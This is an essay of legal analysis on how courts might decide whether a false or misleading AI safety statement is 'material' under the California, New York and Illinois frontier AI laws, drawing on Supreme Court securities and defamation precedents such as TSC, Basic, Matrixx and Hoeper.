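# When a false or misleading AI safety statement is "material" under state frontier AI laws

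## What the California, New York and Illinois laws prohibit

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, mainly by requiring disclosure. A large developer must publish an account of how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, and then follow it. Each law also forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about that risk or how they manage it, and the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that does so. None of the three laws defines "materially". In American law generally, a fact is material if it is important enough to the reader the law is concerned with for an error about it to count legally. Courts have worked out the details mostly in cases about investors and share prices, so applying their answers to statements about bioweapons or loss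 of control requires some argument.

### The three laws

California was the first of the three states to enact its law, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to put safety measures in place before training a model. The successor bill was much narrower and relied on transparency instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 2025 hearing. Newsom signed the successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), an online copy of the code.

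The New York State Legislature passed a bill in 2025. In March 2026 it replaced that text with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which is close to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly then passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

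Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three as versions of one template, and for the clause on false statements this is almost literally true. (New York's amendment has two prints: S.8828, the number that Davis Wright Tremaine uses, and the Assembly's A. 9449, from which the New York wording below comes. Anyone pleading the clause should quote the chapter as signed.)

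All three laws apply to a *frontier developer*, meaning a person or company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York added the revenue test when it amended its law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The law's earlier definition was based on computing power.

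A large developer must write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its use of outside evaluators. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so New York frameworks should contain more statements specific enough to be false.

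Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, this is a short notice with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. In practice, developers publish most of this in a system card, the long technical document that accompanies a model's release, which all three laws allow. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

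| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-statement clause | Business and Professions Code § 22757.12(e) | General Business Law § 1421(4) | Section 10(f) of the Act |
| Clause in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency reports | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
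| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Until 2027, only California's clause can lead to a ruling. Illinois's ban on false statements takes effect that year, twelve months before developers must have a framework. This gap probably matters little, because Illinois defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk and doesn't tie that definition to the 2028 duty. A large developer that operates in California already has such a document, so the Illinois clause seems to apply if the developer misdescribes it in mid-2027.

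### The false-statement clause

The clause prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that their own frontier models pose, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about implementing, or complying with, their own frameworks. The clause exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The enrolled Illinois act has the same clause, start dates and penalties as the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the last stage of passage does not affect the clause's meaning.

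The clause applies to a "statement", and nothing in it limits that word to the documents that the laws require. This looks deliberate, because the neighbouring provisions repeatedly refer to documents that a developer must publish or transmit. An interview, a blog post, a social media thread, a sales presentation or testimony to a legislature all count if they concern a subject the clause covers. The statement does not have to be public. The confidential summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are also statements about catastrophic risk. The laws do not settle when an employee speaks for the company. A chief executive on a podcast almost certainly does, but it is less clear whether a researcher posting from a personal account does.

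The real limit is the subject matter. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
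- it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The clause therefore does not cover false claims about a chatbot's accuracy, political bias or effect on teenagers, however harmful they are. It also does not cover false claims about a competitor's model, because its first part concerns the developer's own models.

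If a developer announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, based on a test it never ran, that is probably a statement about catastrophic risk even if the actual risk was too slight to be "foreseeable and material". Defence counsel could argue from the definition that there was no catastrophic risk for the statement to be about, but the argument is weak. In ordinary English, a denial of a risk is a statement about that risk. The claim to have run a test is also a statement about how the developer manages risk, which the first limb covers separately. And the California Legislature directed that its act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which would be hard to square with a clause that exempted false reassurance whenever the danger turned out to be small.

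### How the wording changed

The clause is the product of two drafting histories, and both help with the points that the final text leaves open.

In California the ban was at first simpler and the penalties more elaborate. The version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July 2025 applied to large developers only and had no good-faith exception. Amendments that the bill's author accepted at that stage extended it to statements about complying with the developer's own safety protocol, the origin of today's second limb. They also set penalties by knowledge and danger:

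- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to cure a first one;
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both;
- up to $1 million for one that was both, rising to $10 million for a repeat.

By 11 September, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again, the good-faith exception had been added and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The committee listed both among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. But the second change also raised the maximum for minor violations. The $10 million maximum had applied only to repeated, knowing and dangerous violations, while the $1 million maximum applies to all violations, including innocent and harmless errors, which the July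 version had capped at $10,000. Whether a violation was knowing no longer determines the maximum penalty, and for false statements it matters only indirectly, through the good-faith exception.

The *Guide to the RAISE Act* summarizes New York's original 2025 act as prohibiting large developers from "knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding their safety protocols and incident disclosures. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations. The 2026 amendment replaced this prohibition with California's clause. The state no longer has to prove that the developer knew a statement was false, and it can act on statements unrelated to a required document. But it must now show that a false statement was *materially* false, which the 2025 wording did not require. The amended law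 also lacks the express reference to omissions, and developers can invoke the good-faith exception.

### What the wording leaves open

The largest gap in the three laws is that none of them defines "materially", although all three define "deploy", "property" and "model weight". New York's law lets a state office make rules to implement the act, and those rules may eventually clarify the term there.

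"Materially false or misleading" is also grammatically ambiguous. It can mean *materially false or materially misleading*, or it can mean *materially false, or misleading to any degree*. An attorney general would prefer the second reading, because the state would not have to prove materiality in any case pleaded as a misleading statement. The drafting gives that reading some support. The 2025 New York text attached "materially" directly to "misleading", so New York's drafters knew how to write it that way. In California, liberal construction also supports the second reading.

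The first reading is still better because an adverb before a short matched pair normally modifies both words. More importantly, nearly every false statement is also misleading, so a prosecutor who couldn't show that a falsehood was material could call it misleading and win anyway, and "materially" would have almost no effect. It would also be strange to excuse a trivial lie but penalise a trivial ambiguity. Cautious enforcers would prepare to prove materiality whether they allege that a statement is false or misleading.

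The third open point is whether the clause covers omissions. It prohibits statements and does not separately ban omissions. Under amendments proposed in California in July 2025, an outside auditor could not knowingly "omit a material fact" from its report, but that ban applied only to auditors and was dropped along with the audit requirement. New York's 2026 amendment removed that state's reference to omissions. A court would have good reason to conclude that silence alone does not violate the clause.

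The laws therefore cover harmful omissions in only two ways. First, an omission can make a literally true statement misleading. If a developer reports that its model passed four tests for help with bioweapons but does not mention that it failed a fifth, its statement may well be misleading. Second, a developer can omit something the laws require it to disclose. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the results of its risk assessments, so a report without that summary does not comply, and the laws penalise that separately. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

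### The other uses of "material"

The statutes do not define "material" for false statements, and their other uses of "material" and "materially" do not supply a definition. Most of those uses describe the size of a risk or a causal contribution. A "material risk" is a risk of some real size, and a model that "materially contributes" to a death played a real part in causing it. A false statement can only be important to somebody, and these phrases do not help identify to whom it must be important. The legislatures also set no minimum probability for a "material risk".

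A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislatures evidently thought that some changes to a safety commitment matter enough that developers should publicly disclose and explain them. If changing a particular commitment would have triggered that duty, the developer will struggle to argue that misdescribing the same commitment was trivial. This argument is useful for statements about the framework's contents but not for statements about test results, and the laws do not define "material modification" either.

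From 2028, Illinois also requires outside auditors to describe any "material deviations" from the act's requirements. The phrase implies that some deviations are immaterial, but it applies to what auditors must report and does not limit what the attorney general may sue over.

New York and Illinois also penalise some false information without requiring it to be material, which is perhaps more telling than any of these points. Both states make large developers file a separate disclosure statement with ownership and contact details, and both allow a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct "false information" in it. Because the legislatures added a materiality requirement to the clause on catastrophic risk, a court should assume that they meant to leave some false statements unpenalised there.

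### When materiality decides the case

Materiality matters less often than the prominence of the clause suggests, because the penalty provisions also list violations that do not require it. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework. In Illinois, it is also liable if it skips the required audit. The provisions for these violations do not use the word "materially", and the good-faith exception does not apply to them.

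California's legislature, at least, left the word "material" out there deliberately. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill could bring a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for a 60-day right to cure and for enforcement to focus on "material failures to comply". The signed act includes neither change.

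Suppose a framework commits the developer to test every new model for cyberattack capability before release, and the developer skips the test for one model. The developer has breached its framework, and the attorney general does not need to prove anything more to establish a violation. If the system card also claims that the test took place, that is a second violation, but the state has to show that the claim was material. If the developer instead runs the test as promised but reports a better result than it got, it may not have breached the framework, depending on the framework's wording. The case would then depend on the false-statement clause. The state would also have to rely on that clause if an executive exaggerated the company's safeguards in an interview, or if the framework were so loosely worded that hardly any conduct could breach it.

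An attorney general could argue that a transparency report with a false summary of test results is not a "compliant document", since the law requires a summary of the actual results. If that argument succeeded, the state could penalise any error in a required summary, even an honest and immaterial one. A court would probably resist the argument for small errors, because it would deprive "materially" and the good-faith exception of any effect in the documents where they matter most. The argument is stronger when a summary is so wrong that it amounts to no summary, but an error that large would usually be material anyway.

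All three laws tie the penalty a court sets to the severity of the violation, so a trivial breach of a framework is still a violation but should bring a small penalty. How violations are counted may matter more. If a developer repeats one false claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview, and each counts separately, the maximum penalty is $3 million in California and $7 million in each of the other two states. If the three count as one violation, the maximum is $1 million in every state. The statutes do not specify how to count them. Even the higher figures are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a public finding that it misled people about catastrophic risk might well hurt it more than the fine.

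Only the attorney general can bring these cases. The California and Illinois laws state this expressly, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) interprets New York's law the same way.

The first limb forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead, but the penalty provisions in all three states apply only to large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that lies about its bioweapons testing therefore breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. The mismatch may be an accident of late drafting in California, where the July bill regulated only large developers and the two-tier scheme was added later. In California and Illinois, employees responsible for critical safety incidents are still protected from retaliation if they report a violation of the act, including one by a smaller developer. All three laws also leave duties under other statutes intact, so a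 smaller developer may face a penalty under a general consumer-protection or fraud statute.

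## How securities law decides whether a statement is material

The federal rule behind most of the case law on "material" does not define the word either. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading. The US Supreme Court has defined "material" in a handful of decisions since 1976. Those decisions do not bind a state court interpreting its own state's AI law, but the court will probably start from them because the state clauses use very similar words.

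### What a reasonable shareholder would consider important

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) arose from a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family, and National's nominees took five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The board then approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National, though the National nominees who attended abstained. TSC's shareholders would receive National preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The companies sent shareholders a proxy statement, which explains a proposal before a vote, and the deal went through. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the proxy statement had left out facts about National's control of TSC and how good the terms were.

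The court of appeals sided with Northway, treating as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court reversed because "might" was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". It held that a fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important" when voting. Northway had to show that the fact would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, but not that the truth would have changed anyone's vote.

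The Court also phrased the test as whether the missing fact was likely to have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The total mix is everything the reader already had. For example, the proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that another National executive chaired TSC's executive committee. The Court would not call these omissions obviously important, even though TSC's board was supposed to be bargaining with National, because readers already knew that National had influence over TSC. The proxy statement prominently disclosed the 34% stake, the five nominees and the jobs they held at National. The Court added in a footnote that leaving out the stake and the nominees would have made the proxy statement materially misleading as a matter of law.

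The parties also disagreed about the size of the premium TSC's shareholders were getting. The proxy statement cited a bank's opinion that it was a "substantial premium" over the market price. A holder of common stock could calculate a premium of 22% from the prices in the document. That calculation valued National's warrants at $5.25 each, but the bank had valued them at about $3.50 because National was about to issue many more. Using the lower value, the court of appeals calculated a premium of 2%. The companies replied that the premium should be measured against TSC's share price in early October, before news of the deal pushed it up, and this gave 14%.

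The Supreme Court left the trier of fact (a jury, or a judge if there is no jury) to decide whether shareholders would have made the misleading calculation and whether the difference was material. A judge should settle materiality without a trial only if reasonable people could not disagree about it.

### The worry about too much disclosure

The Court rejected the "might" standard partly because managers, fearing liability for leaving out trifles, would disclose everything and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Shareholders would then find it harder to pick out the important facts.

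AI developers can make the same argument against a low bar under the state laws, but it is stronger for misleading omissions than for false statements. A developer can avoid a misleading omission by adding text, so a low bar for omissions tends to make documents longer. A developer would normally fix a false statement by correcting or dropping it, so a low bar for false statements would mainly encourage developers to check their claims or make fewer of them. Fewer claims would also be a loss, especially in interviews and blog posts, where the state laws don't require developers to say anything.

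The Court was also thinking of liability that "can be great indeed", in lawsuits that any shareholder could bring. Under the AI laws, only an attorney general can sue, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. One principle in *TSC* also favours enforcement. Courts should resolve doubts about how critical a misstated fact was in favour of the people the rule protects, because managers control what goes into a proxy statement.

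### Events that may never happen

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the *TSC* test to an event that might never happen, whereas the facts omitted in *TSC* were already true when the shareholders voted. From September 1976, officers and directors of Basic Incorporated discussed a possible merger with another company, Combustion Engineering. In October 1977 Basic's president told a newspaper that no merger negotiations were under way, and twice in 1978 the company said it knew of no development that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

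Basic wanted a rule that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. Supporters of the rule argued that news of tentative talks would mislead investors, that secrecy helps deals succeed and that managers need a clear line. The Court replied to the first argument that investors are not "nitwits" and can understand that mergers fall through. It said the need for secrecy may be a reason to let a company stay silent but doesn't affect whether a fact is important. It also said that a rule being convenient for managers doesn't show that it matches what investors care about.

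A developer may have good security reasons to withhold the details of a bioweapons test, and the state laws let it redact them. But as in securities law, a good reason for secrecy doesn't make a false account of the test any less material.

The Court also rejected the court of appeals' rule that merger talks become material when a company denies them. A false statement does not violate Rule 10b-5 "if the misrepresented fact is otherwise insignificant". By the same reasoning, critics who prove that an AI developer lied about a minor detail have not yet shown that the detail was material.

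The Court replaced both rules with a test that a lower court had formulated in 1968, now usually called the probability-magnitude test. It balances the "indicated probability" of an event against its "anticipated magnitude", in light of the company's activity as a whole. An unlikely merger can therefore be material, particularly for a small company, because being bought out is the most important thing that can happen to it.

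Suppose a company's shares trade at $30 and a buyer is discussing a merger at $45 a share. If the talks have a 10% chance of succeeding, they add 10% of the $15 difference, or $1.50, to the value of each share. A shareholder who believes a false denial of the talks and sells at $30 loses out on that $1.50, or 5% of the price. Suppose the company is also 90% likely to sell a warehouse, which would add 50 cents a share. That prospect is worth 45 cents a share, so the unlikely merger matters more than three times as much as the likely sale. If the merger had a 1% chance instead, the talks would be worth 15 cents a share, and many investors would ignore them.

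The same talks could easily be material to the target's investors and immaterial to the buyer's. The total premium is $150 million. Even if all of it were wasted, a 10% chance of losing it would cost the buyer $15 million on average, which is 0.05% of the value of a $30 billion company.

The Court did not require this multiplication or set a threshold. To assess probability, it suggested looking at evidence such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. To assess magnitude, it suggested looking at the size of the companies and the likely premium. It sent the case back without deciding whether Basic's talks were material. It did not address forecasts such as earnings projections. A later case, *Omnicare*, deals with opinions.

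In *Basic*, the Court found no authority for varying the materiality standard according to who brings the case. By the same reasoning, a state attorney general could not ask for a lower standard just because the state is suing. A footnote in *Basic* says that insiders' trades can be evidence that a fact was material. Similarly, what an AI developer's staff did when they learned of a test result could be evidence that the result was material.

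### Evidence that falls short of statistical proof

Companies often have to decide what to say about a danger while the evidence is still thin. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (March 2011) concerned Zicam, a cold remedy. Zicam's nasal products brought in 70% of Matrixx's product revenues, according to *Decision Matrixx Initiatives Inc v Siracusano Rejects Bright Line Rule*, by the law firm Davis Polk. Investors alleged that up to 23 Zicam users had reportedly lost their sense of smell by early 2004, according to *Manufacturer Can Be Sued for Failing to Disclose Adverse Reports*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Matrixx did not disclose these reports. It told the market that revenues would rise by 50% and then by 80%, and it publicly dismissed the link between Zicam and loss of smell, according to a case summary in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011).

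The Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that the reports could not be material unless they were statistically significant, meaning roughly that there were too many to put down to chance. The law firm Rimon's *Supreme Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" as Threshold for Required Securities Disclosure* summarises the Court's reasoning that medical experts and regulators often act on evidence that doesn't meet that standard, so reasonable investors may too. The Court instead looked to the "source, content, and context of the reports".

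This fits the probability-magnitude test. A significance test limits how often false alarms occur, but it doesn't account for the harm of missing a real danger. For a company that depends on one product, even a modest chance that the product destroys people's sense of smell is important. The same reasoning applies easily to AI evaluations, which sometimes rest on few trials. A developer could not call a worrying result immaterial just because the sample was too small to rule out chance.

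The Court in *Matrixx* was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it assumed the investors' allegations were true. It did not require companies to disclose every report of harm, and statistical significance is still relevant, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* points out. Brecher's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* criticised the ruling for leaving companies less sure of what "material" means. That is a fair description of its effect, but the Court had already put accuracy ahead of certainty in *Basic*.

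Matrixx's statements about its own research are especially relevant to AI developers. The company issued a press release suggesting that studies had confirmed that Zicam did not cause loss of smell, but it had done no such studies. The Court described this as the most significant fact. The evidence at the time could not show whether Zicam was dangerous, so the press release was misleading about how much anyone knew, even if Zicam later turned out to be safe.

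### Small errors in numbers

Accountants had developed a bright line of their own: many treated an error of less than 5% as immaterial unless something egregious was going on. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. The company and its auditor conclude from the percentage alone that the errors are immaterial. The SEC's staff rejected that reasoning. They accepted 5% as a first step but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. They listed several questions that could make a small error material:

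- Does it concern something that the company can measure precisely, or an estimate, and how imprecise is the estimate?
- Does it hide a change in earnings or another trend?
- Does it hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations?
- Does it turn a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss?
- Does it concern a part of the business that the company has presented as important?
- Does it affect whether the company complies with regulations?
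- Does it affect whether the company complies with its loans or other contracts?
- Does it increase managers' pay?
- Does it conceal an unlawful transaction?

Several of these questions are about errors that move a company from one side of a threshold to the other. If a company loses $1 million and reports a $1 million profit, the $2 million error may be tiny compared with its revenue, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the company makes money. In AI safety, the closest equivalent is an error that moves a test score from above a developer's danger threshold to below it.

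The SEC staff considered intent potentially strong evidence that an error is material, because managers who falsify a figure presumably think that readers care about it. Intent alone does not make an error material, however. Companies must also consider their errors both individually and together, and they can't excuse a material error because another offsets it. If a company materially overstates its revenue, the error is still material when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves the profit figure correct.

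The bulletin gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a binding rule. It also leaves companies a lot of discretion. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases it reviews, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. The SEC had asked about these cases, so they may not be typical. But they show that companies can use context to argue that a large error is immaterial, as well as to conclude that a small one is material, and the company usually makes the first judgement.

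### Half-truths and silence

A company may be free not to disclose a fact even if the fact is highly material. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned Macquarie's failure to discuss a new fuel rule in its public offering documents. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were using less of its storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the rule's threat to its business and that its silence was therefore fraud.

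The Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, does not reach pure omissions. It does reach half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical information. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. Moab and the federal government argued that investors know what companies must disclose, so they take silence to mean that there is nothing to report. The Court replied that this reading would remove the words "statements made" from the rule. It added that Congress knew how to penalise the omission of required facts, because it had done so in another statute, which covers the documents companies file when they offer securities.

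*Macquarie* therefore supports the view that silence alone does not violate the state AI laws' false-statement clause, which also covers only "statements". A state attorney general can still penalise a missing summary under the separate disclosure duties, much as the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules.

The Court declined to say when a statement becomes a half-truth, which will often be the harder question. Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, argues that pure silence is rare and that many courts read disclosures too narrowly, sentence by sentence, instead of as part of a conversation. He imagines a chief executive who has just learned that the company's largest customers are unhappy with a product. She gives investors a planned talk about two other developments, both real and encouraging, and leaves out the problem. Each sentence may be true, but investors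 who came to find out how the company is doing would be misled.

The broader an AI developer's statement is, the more facts can make it misleading. If a developer states in a system card only that a model passed a cyberattack test, that probably implies nothing about biology. But if the developer states that it tested for catastrophic risks and found none that should delay release, an undisclosed failure on a biology test makes the statement misleading. Courts may, however, dismiss the vaguest assurances as puffery, meaning promotional talk that nobody would rely on.

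### The five steps and their assumptions

Together, these decisions suggest five steps for judging materiality, illustrated here with *Basic*:

1. Identify the statement, and the fact that it gets wrong or leaves out. Basic's president said that no merger negotiations were under way, and the disputed fact was the contact with Combustion.
2. Identify the reader. This was a reasonable investor, who understood that merger talks often fail.
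3. Identify the decision that the reader had to make. Basic's shareholders had to decide whether to sell at the current price.
4. Set out the context. The newspaper report of the first denial also mentioned rumours of a $25 bid from a different company. Justice Byron White, who dissented in part, noted that the shares kept reaching record highs despite the denials, which suggests that many investors did not believe them.
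5. Weigh the fact. The question is whether it would probably have had real significance for that reader, making that decision, in that context. If the fact concerns an uncertain event, its weight depends on both probability and size.

These steps work well for securities partly because investors all care what the shares are worth, so they want to know similar things. But the readers of a system card include legislators, customers, insurers, biosecurity officials and members of the public. An error about how well a developer protects its model weights could be very important to an intelligence agency and irrelevant to a hospital considering using the model.

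Shareholders also have a decision to make, such as how to vote or whether to sell, and a court can ask how much a fact would have mattered to that decision. Someone who reads a safety framework because they are worried about AI may have no such decision to make. A court would have to decide whether it is enough that the framework affects their opinion of the company or their support for regulation.

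Finally, securities cases have a market price. A merger and a warehouse sale can both be measured by their effect on it, and event studies, which measure how share prices respond to news, provide evidence of that effect. In *Basic*, the Court also let investors who might never have read the denials rely on a presumption that they had trusted the market price. Catastrophic risk has no such price, and even if a developer's shares trade publicly, their price mainly reflects what shareholders stand to gain or lose. Most victims of a catastrophe might not own any shares, so a false safety claim could hide a serious danger to the public without moving the share price.

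## Choosing the reader to whom the statement must matter

In *Air Wisconsin Airlines Corp. v. Hoeper* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court adapted the investor test to public safety. The Court had to decide whether an airline's warning about one of its pilots was materially false. It kept the formula from *TSC* but replaced the shareholder deciding how to vote with a security officer deciding how to respond to a threat. The state AI laws need a similar replacement, though it is less obvious who should take the shareholder's place.

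### The pilot and the security officer

William Hoeper had to qualify on a new type of aircraft to keep his job at Air Wisconsin, but he failed the test three times. In December 2004, during simulator training for his final attempt, he performed badly, tossed his headset, swore and accused the instructor of "railroading the situation". Hoeper also belonged to a federal programme that lets pilots carry guns to defend the cockpit. His managers discussed past attacks by disgruntled airline employees, and one manager phoned the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA ordered Hoeper's flight home to return to the gate, removed him and searched him, but his gun was at his house in Denver.

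Hoeper sued for defamation and won a judgment of almost $1.2 million. Federal law gives airlines immunity for such reports unless they know that a report is false or are reckless about whether it is true. The Supreme Court held that an airline keeps its immunity unless the report was also *materially* false. A falsehood is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable security officer would consider it important" in deciding how to respond. Hoeper did not have to prove exactly what the TSA would have done if it had known the truth.

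In an ordinary defamation case, the question is whether a falsehood harms someone's reputation in the community. *U.S. Supreme Court Adds "Relevant Reader or Listener" to "Material Falsity" Defamation* (Nemsick, 2014) quotes the Court's explanation that "the identity of the relevant reader or listener varies according to context". The Court's example was a caller who tells the TSA, "My adulterous husband is carrying a gun onto a flight." If the husband is faithful, the word "adulterous" damages his reputation and is therefore material to a defamation claim, but it has no bearing on the danger a security officer has to assess.

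The Court then went through what the airline had said:

- Hoeper "may be armed". This was literally true. Hoeper argued that the airline should have added that it had no reason to think he had the gun with him. The Court replied that an officer who knew he was in the gun programme and upset about losing his job would have wanted to check anyway.
- Hoeper "was terminated today". This was false, because Air Wisconsin fired him the next day. But everyone involved knew what was coming, and no reasonable officer would care whether an angry pilot had just lost his job or was about to.
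- Hoeper was "unstable", and the airline was concerned about his "mental stability". The Court saw no material difference between this and an accurate report that he had "blown up" at work. Managers really were worried about what he might do next, even if some of them would have put it differently.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Elena Kagan, accepted the test but thought a jury could find the third statement materially false. The instructor had testified that he considered Hoeper "perfectly safe to get on an airplane". Scalia wrote that millions of harmless travellers lose their tempers, whereas "mentally unstable" suggests someone alarmingly unpredictable. The majority thought the possible gun and the coming dismissal would have worried the TSA whatever words the airline used, but Scalia thought they made accuracy more important because they made the TSA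 more likely to act on a false label.

The same disagreement could arise over an AI model. Suppose a developer misreports one of five bioweapons tests but accurately reports alarming results on the other four. The developer would argue, like the majority, that officials already had enough reason to act. The attorney general would argue, like Scalia, that the fifth result mattered more because the others were so worrying.

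The Court's leniency about wording should not extend to most AI cases. Congress wanted airline staff to report threats quickly, so the Court didn't want to punish them for an ill-chosen phrase. The airline's errors also exaggerated the danger. A developer usually has much longer to write a system card, and its errors are more likely to understate the danger. The nearest equivalent to the airline's phone call is an urgent incident report. All three states give developers 24 hours to disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a developer that gets a detail wrong in that time has a good case for the same leniency.

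### A safety official

The false-statement clauses in the state laws don't specify a reader. But the California and New York legislatures both found that mandatory reporting was needed to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, so the government is an obvious candidate. The Illinois bill opens with definitions instead of findings.

Each law also designates an agency to receive safety information: the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency in Illinois. Developers send these agencies summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. The public never sees those summaries, so an official is the only sensible reader to choose for them.

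Courts have a well-established test for lies told to officials. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States* (1988) concerned the government's attempt to revoke the citizenship of Juozas Kungys, who gave a false date and place of birth when he became an American citizen in 1954. The Court held that a false statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" the officials' decision. The lie need not be likely to change the outcome, or even to prevent an investigation. The Court said it would make little difference if there was a 30% chance that the truth would have led to an investigation and a 30% chance that the investigation would have uncovered the important facts. Together, those figures give only a 9% chance that the officials would have found the facts.

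The "natural tendency" test in *Kungys* sounds easier to meet than *Hoeper*'s "substantial likelihood", and similar to the "might" standard that the Court rejected in *TSC*. But the justices don't seem to see much difference. In *Hoeper*, Scalia said he agreed with the majority about the security officer test, yet described it as a "natural tendency" test. In a close case, an attorney general will still quote *Kungys* and a developer will quote *Hoeper*. *Kungys* fits best when a developer files something false with a state agency, since that line of cases is about lies told directly to officials. *Hoeper* is closer to *TSC* and is the safer choice for published documents and interviews.

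Scalia and two other justices concluded that the government had not shown Kungys's own lie to be material. His birth date and birthplace did not affect whether he qualified for citizenship, and the government had not shown that the truth would predictably have led officials to facts that did. The government also pointed out that a truthful answer in 1954 would have contradicted his earlier visa application and made officials suspicious. The three justices replied that materiality depends on what officials would have learned from the true fact, not on how they would have reacted to the contradiction.

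Critics often find contradictions between AI developers' public statements. If a system card dates a bioweapons test to May and a blog post dates it to March, the mismatch may be worth investigating, but it is not material by itself. It becomes material if, for example, the March date means that the developer tested an early version of the model and never the one it released.

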